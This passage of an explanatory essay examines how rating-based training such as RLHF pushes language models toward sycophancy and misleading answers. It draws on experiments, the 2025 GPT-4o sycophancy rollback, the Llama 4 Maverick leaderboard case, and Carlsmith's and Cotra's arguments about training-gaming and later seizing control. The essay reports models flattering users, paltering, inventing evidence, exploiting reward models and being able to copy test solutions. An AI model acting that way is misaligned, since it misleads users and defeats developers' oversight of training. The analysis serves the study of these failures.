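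The corrected experiment shows that accuracy can rise substantially under the same kind of reward, but a model can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as it did in the corrected experiment, while the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. Wrong answers that raters accept would then fall from about 24% of all answers to 20%. People would be slightly better off overall, but would have more trouble recognizing the errors that remained. Only a new human study could show whether this happens.

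### Later tests

A later experiment with real people avoids one of the two problems. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in an imaginary online store. The chatbot could always see a table of each product's true features, so it had the information it needed to answer truthfully. The customer could not see the table and had to rely on the chatbot.

The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama 3 model. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For one version, it judged them immediately after the decision to buy. For the other, it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out. In simulations, training on immediate judgments steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their actual outcomes got worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a model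 trained this way recommended two that did not have it. A model trained on the later judgments told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Then 200 people used the two chatbots, 100 people each. They rated the service on a five-point scale right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. The researchers scored each outcome as 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet their requirements, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

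| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but they initially rated it as highly as other people rated the second. A company that asked for ratings at the end of each chat would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots' ratings.

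This experiment supports Wen and colleagues' general concern, because the chatbot misled people even though it had access to the truth. But it does not replicate their result, because a language model gave the training feedback and the human study had no untrained chatbot for comparison. The study therefore shows that one kind of training was worse than another, but not that either made the original model more misleading. Participants also chose from a few fixed actions and read replies the chatbots had written in advance, so they had little chance to question a doubtful claim.

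*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF, and reports that the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. Misleading language also increased on a separate set of political questions, where the model had no product to recommend, though some of the increases were small. Vague qualifiers rose by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and paltering and unverified claims by about 4% each.

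## What happened when products were tuned to user approval

Companies have also tuned released products to user approval, and two cases from April 2025 have unusually detailed public records. Because these cases involve large models and real users, they are more realistic than most training experiments. But they have no control group, so it is hard to tell which change caused which effect.

### The GPT-4o update

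In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to it on April 24 and 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained what had happened first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

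OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, based on things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

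Before its release, the model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users in the A/B tests had liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

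*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update was one of a handful of candidates and did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

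Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and restored an earlier version over the next two days.

The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release checks and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

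### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look harmless when tested separately can together make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frank answer originally scores 1 point higher and that each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.4 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

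Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting later, are more definite about the cause. They write that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is probably part of the explanation, but OpenAI's two accounts include no results for the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so we can only guess how much of the effect the reward caused.

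There is also some evidence that the new reward was not the only cause. The version that OpenAI restored was already sycophantic, and it dated from late March, before the new reward arrived in late April. OpenAI kept that version anyway to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. User feedback may still have contributed to the March version's sycophancy, because OpenAI's shorter account describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company ordinarily teaches its models.

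### Whether the users were mistaken

The update clearly shows that a model can do better on approval metrics even if its makers judge it worse a few days later. It is much less clear whether the users who liked it were wrong, because nobody published a comparison of their ratings with gold labels. They may have given a thumbs-up to supportive answers that were also good. The model could then have learned to be supportive where that was inappropriate, even though few individual ratings were wrong.

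OpenAI's first explanation was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. This is plausible, because a compliment that is pleasant once may be tiresome the tenth time. But many complaints came within hours or days, so length of exposure cannot fully explain them. The people who complained may also have differed from the average person in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and a change can please most people while annoying a large minority.

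The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called this kind of circularity "perilous".

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. We cannot tell from these cases how often the chatbot was the cause. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if all of them switched from approving to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. They might instead approve, as the vulnerable simulated users did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

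Some people still preferred GPT-4o after long use, so their preference was not a hasty reaction to a single answer. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. They were a small, self-selected group, and they were defending a different version from the withdrawn update. Their preference could have been a matter of taste or an attachment that was bad for some of them, and ratings cannot distinguish the two.

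### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its position on Chatbot Arena, but the version on the leaderboard was different from the one the public could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the leaderboard version, which Meta had labeled experimental, ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the released version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled replies.

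In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customized model's contests, changed their rules and added the released version to the leaderboard. It came 32nd, below several older models, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

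The rankings were:

| Version | Ranking method | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Votes alone | 2nd |
| Experimental | Corrected for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released | As listed after the site added it | 32nd |

The Decoder reported the fall from second to fifth. The experimental version also dropped when Chen and colleagues corrected for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting. The emojis probably won it few votes, since their weight in the researchers' regression was about zero (−0.004). More likely, they accompanied a cheerful, expansive style that voters liked for other reasons.

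The figures do not show that style accounts for three places and substance for the other 27. The gaps between places on a leaderboard vary in size, and voters may have liked aspects of the experimental version's style that no one counted, such as humor or a personal tone, or its answers may have been more useful. Meta changed the model in an unknown number of ways, and the rankings do not show which of the two versions was more accurate.

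The gap between the two versions shows how far a company can raise a model's leaderboard rank by tuning it for votes. Anyone who chose Maverick for its rank would have received a model that voters liked much less. This was mainly a failure of disclosure, and it would have misled people even if every vote had been sound.

### Votes from users and judgments from annotators

Both cases concern ordinary users, so they are weaker evidence about the paid annotators whose judgments companies also use in training. A company can instruct annotators to penalize flattery, test them on known examples and dismiss those who do badly. The flattery is also seldom aimed at them. Annotators may still overlook mistakes in a long or confident answer as often as users do, but neither case included a test of this.

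The GPT-4o update could even be some evidence in favor of annotators. If the primary reward that had restrained sycophancy came largely from their judgments, they were correcting for a weakness in users' votes. But OpenAI does not say what that reward was based on, and it may have come from written rules or AI graders instead.

### How companies use feedback now

OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy while training GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the scores as a reward to reduce it (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and a GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

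These are large improvements, though a model trained against a sycophancy score may partly learn the quirks of whatever produces the score. OpenAI also continued to learn from users in other ways. It trained GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer each question, on users' preferences, on when they switched models, and on measured correctness.

Commercial pressure pushed in the opposite direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman was putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious projects. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* adds, citing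 *The Wall Street Journal*, that he wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy, but it could also mean correcting for sycophancy.

Anthropic has described using feedback to find difficult test cases. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not.

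The researchers turned these patterns of pushback into artificial conversations for training. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles, so this part of the training did not depend on users' approval. To test the new models, the researchers used real conversations, shared by users through the thumbs buttons, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies had been their own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused this, because much else had changed between the models. The grader was also a Claude model and may share some blind spots with the models it grades.

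One of OpenAI's accuracy tests now uses conversations that users have flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, reports the results. An AI grader with web access found roughly 60% fewer errors from the larger of two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, than from its predecessor, and roughly 30% fewer from the smaller one, Luna. Like other tests built on reported mistakes, this one probably underrepresents errors that are hard to notice. It is therefore reassuring that Sol improved by about as much on two other sets of questions, one of which covered medicine, law and finance.

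The company also corrects its health scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria on a grader's list. On the HealthBench test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so its score rose from 52.1 to 55.0. The correction removes an incentive to write more, but it will sometimes penalize useful detail.

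The August document has no separate section on sycophancy, but it describes a new disagreement between tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Experiments with real users found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed.

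## How much reward the errors offer a model that pursues ratings

Rating errors matter most in training when the answer that earns the highest reward is not the best one, and the difference in reward is large enough for training to detect. This is an exploitable divergence. Random errors and scoring every answer too generously do not create one. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a study with simulated users, describes a divergence that exists for only some people, like the one in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In the 2026 study, most feedback roughly matches the true value of an answer, but "gameable" users reward answers that harm them later.

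A model might exploit rating errors out of habit or on purpose. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls the deliberate version training-gaming, in which a model understands how its developers train it and aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer may value the reviews for their own sake or want them as a means to a raise. An engineer who only wants to make good widgets will also get good reviews, as long as the reviewers can recognize a good widget.

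### The argument that errors favor gaming

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) argues that raters' mistakes give an advantage to a model that pursues ratings. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model largely on human feedback and takes only obvious safety measures. An honest model tells raters the truth whether or not they believe it, while a model that pursues ratings tells the truth only when that earns more reward. Both earn the same reward where raters are right, and the honest model earns less where they are wrong. The honest model can therefore at best match the other's reward, and only if training contains no situation in which a model could tell that deception would earn more.

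In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains the model in the 1400s, and the model gets more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. In more ordinary examples, the model might make itself seem more hardworking than it is, or recommend quick fixes because raters underestimate their long-term downsides.

If a worse answer earns more reward than a better one on a share q of prompts, by an average of g, then a model that pursues ratings earns q × g more per prompt than an honest model. This advantage may be tiny, but it cannot be negative unless the pursuit itself lowers the model's reward. More careful raters would reduce q, but Cotra doubts that they would reduce it to zero, because a capable model could look for the mistakes that careful people still make.

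Cotra does not expect white lies and flattery to do great damage during training. She worries that a model that has learned to pursue ratings might later seize control of them, once it has more power and people can no longer follow its work.

Carlsmith agrees that careless feedback would probably reward models for seeming better than they are, but points out that this doesn't determine their goals. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but the model's goal could be reward, helpfulness or something else that happened to produce the same actions. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a capable, goal-directed model trained in roughly this way would perform well largely as a strategy for gaining power later. That estimate covers only this kind of training-gaming.

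### How training enlarges a small lean

A small advantage in reward can still change a model's answers a great deal. Suppose a model can give two answers to a prompt, one correct and one convincing but wrong, and starts by giving the wrong one with probability p₀. Training looks for a new probability, p, that earns a high average reward, minus a penalty of strength b for moving away from the starting model. If the wrong answer scores higher by g, training maximizes

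p × g − b × [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(g / b).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(g / b). Suppose the model initially gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9, and 55% of raters prefer that answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts its score ahead by g = ln(55/45), or 0.20. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the model gives the wrong answer 45% of the time. Halving b squares the factor and raises the share to 86%.

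| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Lead in reward | Wrong answers after training, b = 0.1 | Wrong answers after training, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 86% | 99.7% |

With b = 0.1, the factor is (55/45)¹⁰, as though training applied the raters' slight preference ten times. If 55% of raters instead prefer the correct answer, the same process almost eliminates the wrong one.

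These figures assume that the reward model matches the raters' average preference exactly and that training runs to completion. Real training only approximates this. The value of b means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving b. The table therefore shows how strong the effect can be, but does not predict how any particular product will behave.

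If the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, by however small a margin, best-of-N sampling picks it whenever it appears among the candidates. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight draws and a 97% chance in 32.

### Why the average error rate is a poor guide

The direction in which raters lean on each prompt matters much more than how often they are wrong overall. Imagine two groups of raters, each training a model that starts with 10% wrong answers on every prompt:

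| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose the wrong answer | 45% on every prompt | 10% on four-fifths of prompts, 55% on the rest |
| Average error rate | 45% | 19% |
| Wrong answers after training, b = 0.1 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Wrong answers after training, b = 0.05 | 0.2% | 17% |

Group B makes fewer than half as many errors as Group A, but its ratings train a worse model. Group A is barely more accurate than chance, but it is more likely to be right than wrong on every comparison, so a reward model can learn the correct preferences from enough of its ratings. With the weaker penalty, the model trained on Group B's ratings gives more wrong answers than it did before training. A company that checked its raters against gold labels and reported only their average accuracy would choose Group B.

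### Predicting when agreement will increase

Real prompts have many possible answers instead of two. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let a be the share of the model's answers that agree with the belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(score / b) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

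a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀) / [aM₁ + (1 − a)M₀].

Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The term a(1 − a) is close to zero when the model almost never agrees with the false belief, so a model that reliably gives the correct answer has some protection against a biased reward.

Because the averages are exponential, the highest-scoring answers of each kind count most. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can favor agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that gives agreeing answers a lower average score than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower. Extremely weak training would make agreement slightly less common, but with b at 1 or below, training would make it more common, because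 the model would move towards the agreeing answers that raters like.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's error over correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's earlier answer. They had models write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections to each prompt, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

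They then tested whether these averages predict the effect of best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher. This pattern held even though a different model had written the answers used to calculate the averages.

The 30% to 40% is one of the few direct estimates of how often a reward leans the wrong way, but it should not be read as a general error rate:

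- It covers only prompts designed to put pressure on the model, and these are probably a small part of ordinary use.
- The reward models were small, with 7 billion parameters at most, and may have favored agreement where the people behind their training data would not.
- The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth.
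- Some prompts had no clear right answer. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the lean should be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found larger gaps on Chatbot Arena than in Community Alignment, which would fit the suggestion, but those datasets differ in many other ways.

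### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = b × ln(M₁ / M₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the example with two answers, λ is 0.20, exactly the wrong answer's lead, and the model continues to give that answer 10% of the time. The researchers prove that this correction stays closer to the ordinary trained model than any other that prevents the increase. It does not make the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

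To use the correction, a developer must know which beliefs are false. A developer who always knew this could often reward accuracy directly, so the method is most useful where spotting a false belief is easier than judging a whole answer. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. An answer can support a belief by leaving things out, and a model that loses reward for open agreement may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which would be too large for some and too small for others.

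They did not train a model with the correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

### How much training relies on human judgment

Estimating the total reward for exploiting raters requires four quantities: the share of training that relies on human judgment, the share of prompts in that training on which a worse answer scores higher, how much higher it scores, and the chance that training finds that answer.

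The share of reinforcement learning that relies on human judgment has probably fallen. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks or rubrics as a standard stage of training. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers avoided RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt they used in reinforcement learning.

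Even preference training no longer needs human raters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training the reasoning version of its model on 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from a strong model and a rejected one from a much weaker model. The model then went through reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts, using a mix of automatic checks and scores from an AI judge.

Other developers still use human preferences where no automatic check exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one kind of reward for tasks with checkable answers and another, from a reward model trained on preference pairs, for tasks without them. NVIDIA trained a reward model on human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It used this reward model throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, which covered 21 kinds of task, and again in a final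 stage devoted to RLHF.

NVIDIA trained a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), to imitate specialized "teacher" models. The report describes eleven teachers and mentions RLHF for two, one for chat and one for following instructions and stating facts. Some teachers may have far more influence than others, so these counts don't show how much of the training relied on RLHF. But the use of RLHF for these two suggests that human preferences remain important for conversation, where errors of taste and judgment are hardest to check.

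Counting prompts in the last stage of training can also miss the influence of earlier stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that developers often skip preference training when they build reasoning models and agents. But they usually start from a model that has already been through it. Any bias from that earlier training may remain unless the new rewards discourage it.

### How often raters lean the wrong way, and by how much

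No study has measured the share of ordinary training prompts on which raters prefer a worse answer. Miss rates, such as the 73% of planted flaws that labelers overlooked in summaries, do not measure this. When a rater misses an error, both answers look correct, so the rater has no reason to prefer the wrong one unless it is better in some other way.

A simple calculation shows what a wrong lean requires. Suppose a share m of raters miss the error and choose the wrong answer with probability w, while everyone who notices the error chooses the correct answer. The wrong answer then wins a share m × w of the votes, so it needs

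w > 0.5 / m

to gain a majority. If 73% of raters miss the error, the wrong answer must appeal to more than 68% of them. If 51% miss it, as programmers did with wrong assertions, it must appeal to more than 98%. But when 90% missed the error, as with the repeated element in two lists, an appeal of 56% would be enough. Prompts with a wrong lean are therefore probably much rarer than missed errors, and concentrated where the error is very hard to see and the wrong answer is more attractive.

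This calculation assumes that the model could have given the correct answer. When it cannot, the honest alternative is to admit doubt, which raters often mark down, so a confident guess needs much less appeal to be rated higher. According to the critique of Wen and colleagues' study, their model usually could not have answered correctly because it had not received enough of the text. Developers can counter this problem by rewarding a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain, as NVIDIA did with one of the teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA adjusted the reward during training to balance giving correct answers against avoiding invented ones.

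There is more evidence on the size of the lean, but most of it is averaged over many prompts. The strongest features in Sharma and colleagues' regression raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, a lead of 0.24. The lawyers who chose a weaker but longer document 56% of the time gave it a similar lead. An average mixes prompts where raters lean in opposite directions, so the lead on the worst prompts is probably larger than these figures.

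### Whether training finds the wrong answer

Training can only reinforce answers that the model tries. With b = 0.1 and 55% of raters in favor, an answer that the model initially gives 1% of the time rises to 7%, and one that it gives 0.1% of the time rises to 0.7%. With b = 0.05, the same answers reach 36% and 5%. A model that never invents a source will not learn to do so from raters who fail to check sources. Wen and colleagues' model already invented evidence before it was trained on approval, so training could reinforce this behavior.

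More capable models may find more of these answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that NVIDIA's models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model as they became larger and more capable, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before they score had reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger one and trained it on more data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already cited evidence that such exploitation becomes more likely as models improve.

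These observations mostly concern flaws in the reward model, not in the raters. A better reward model would have fewer such flaws but reproduce the raters' errors more faithfully. NVIDIA also examined its model for weaknesses after each round of RLHF and collected new data to correct them. This would remove some errors that raters share, but only those the developers notice.

### An illustrative range

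Multiplying the factors gives a rough idea of the total. The values in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates from any study:

| Factor | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training prompts scored by people or by models of their judgment | 10% | 50% | Descriptions of training, but no reliable share |
| Share of those on which a worse answer scores higher | 2% | 20% | 30% to 40% on prompts with a mistaken user; nothing for ordinary prompts |
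| Share of those on which training finds the worse answer | 25% | 80% | No estimate |
| Average lead of the worse answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | Leans of roughly 52% to 60% in votes and experiments |
| Share of all prompts with a reward for the worse answer | 0.05% | 8% | Product of the first three factors |
| Extra reward per prompt | 0.00005 | 0.032 | Product of all four factors |

The high total is 640 times the low one, so these assumptions cannot support a confident conclusion in either direction. Pursuing ratings earns a model extra reward on one prompt in 2,000 with the low values and on about one in 12 with the high values. Better evidence on the second factor would narrow the range most, because its high value is ten times its low one. The first factor comes next, with a fivefold difference.

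An ordinary mistake that makes an answer lose 73% of the time lowers its score by 1. If all rewards are on the same scale, the low total for the extra reward equals the gain from avoiding one such mistake every 20,000 prompts, and the high total equals the gain from avoiding one every 31 prompts.

### When honesty can compete

Raters mostly prefer the truth, which limits how much a model can gain by deceiving them. On prompts where a correction is rated higher, a model that pursues ratings does best by being honest. Crowdworkers usually chose a correction with an explanation over an answer that agreed with the user, even though a reward model had picked that answer from thousands. Even the small reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored correction on most prompts.

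A model that pursues ratings may also lose some reward by doing so. Carlsmith points out that a model scheming for power has to reason about how its present performance serves its later goals, and that this extra reasoning could make it worse at its tasks. Working out what a rater wants to hear could have a similar effect. At the low end of the range, one additional mistake in 20,000 prompts would cancel the benefit, so an honest model could easily earn more reward. At the high end, a capable model could probably gain more reward than it lost by pursuing ratings.

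Cotra thinks it is dangerous to assume that training will be too weak to find a strategy that earns more reward. This is a good reason to look for exploitable errors, but it doesn't follow that every small advantage will produce a new strategy. A model can learn to flatter users on the few prompts where flattery raises its ratings and stay honest elsewhere. Training will favor a general habit of pursuing ratings only if that habit earns more than a collection of such local responses, which would already receive much of the same reward.

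As automatic checks become more common, they further limit the reward a model can get from raters' errors, but the checks have gaps too. When NVIDIA trained a model to repair software, it had to delete later versions of the code from the test environment and block attempts to download them, because the model could otherwise have copied the solution. Such gaps are often easier to fix than human judgment, since a developer can rewrite a test once and apply it to every prompt.

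Rubrics and AI judges can also bring back the preferences they were meant to replace. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI system turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into scoring rules, then used these to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on rules that played down the same values. The researchers had selected these values because they were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and randomly selected values had effects in both directions. Written rules can therefore encourage agreement, but this result doesn't show that they usually do.

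### Why sycophancy is weak evidence of training-gaming

A model can learn all of these biases without any strategy. The formula for the change in odds includes the starting probability, the reward and the penalty, but has no term for the model's knowledge or goals. Training makes higher-scoring answers more common even if the model has no information that it is being trained.

Carlsmith makes a related point with an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper. If someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans, a reviewer will probably prefer a cheerful yes to a long, uncertain answer about whether the model wants anything at all. The uncertain answer may be closer to the truth, but training will discourage it even if the model isn't pursuing ratings.

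Sycophancy is therefore likely whether or not a model is gaming its training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models game their training, and that 95% of those models are sycophantic, compared with 80% of the rest. Learning that a model is sycophantic then raises the probability that it is gaming its training from 10% to only 11.7%.

Evidence that a model changes its answers depending on who grades them would be stronger. If the model flattered users only when it expected their ratings to affect its training, and corrected them when it expected a fact-checker to score its answers, habit would be a poor explanation. This would still not be conclusive, because a model that was only trying to follow instructions could interpret the mention of a fact-checker as a request for accuracy.
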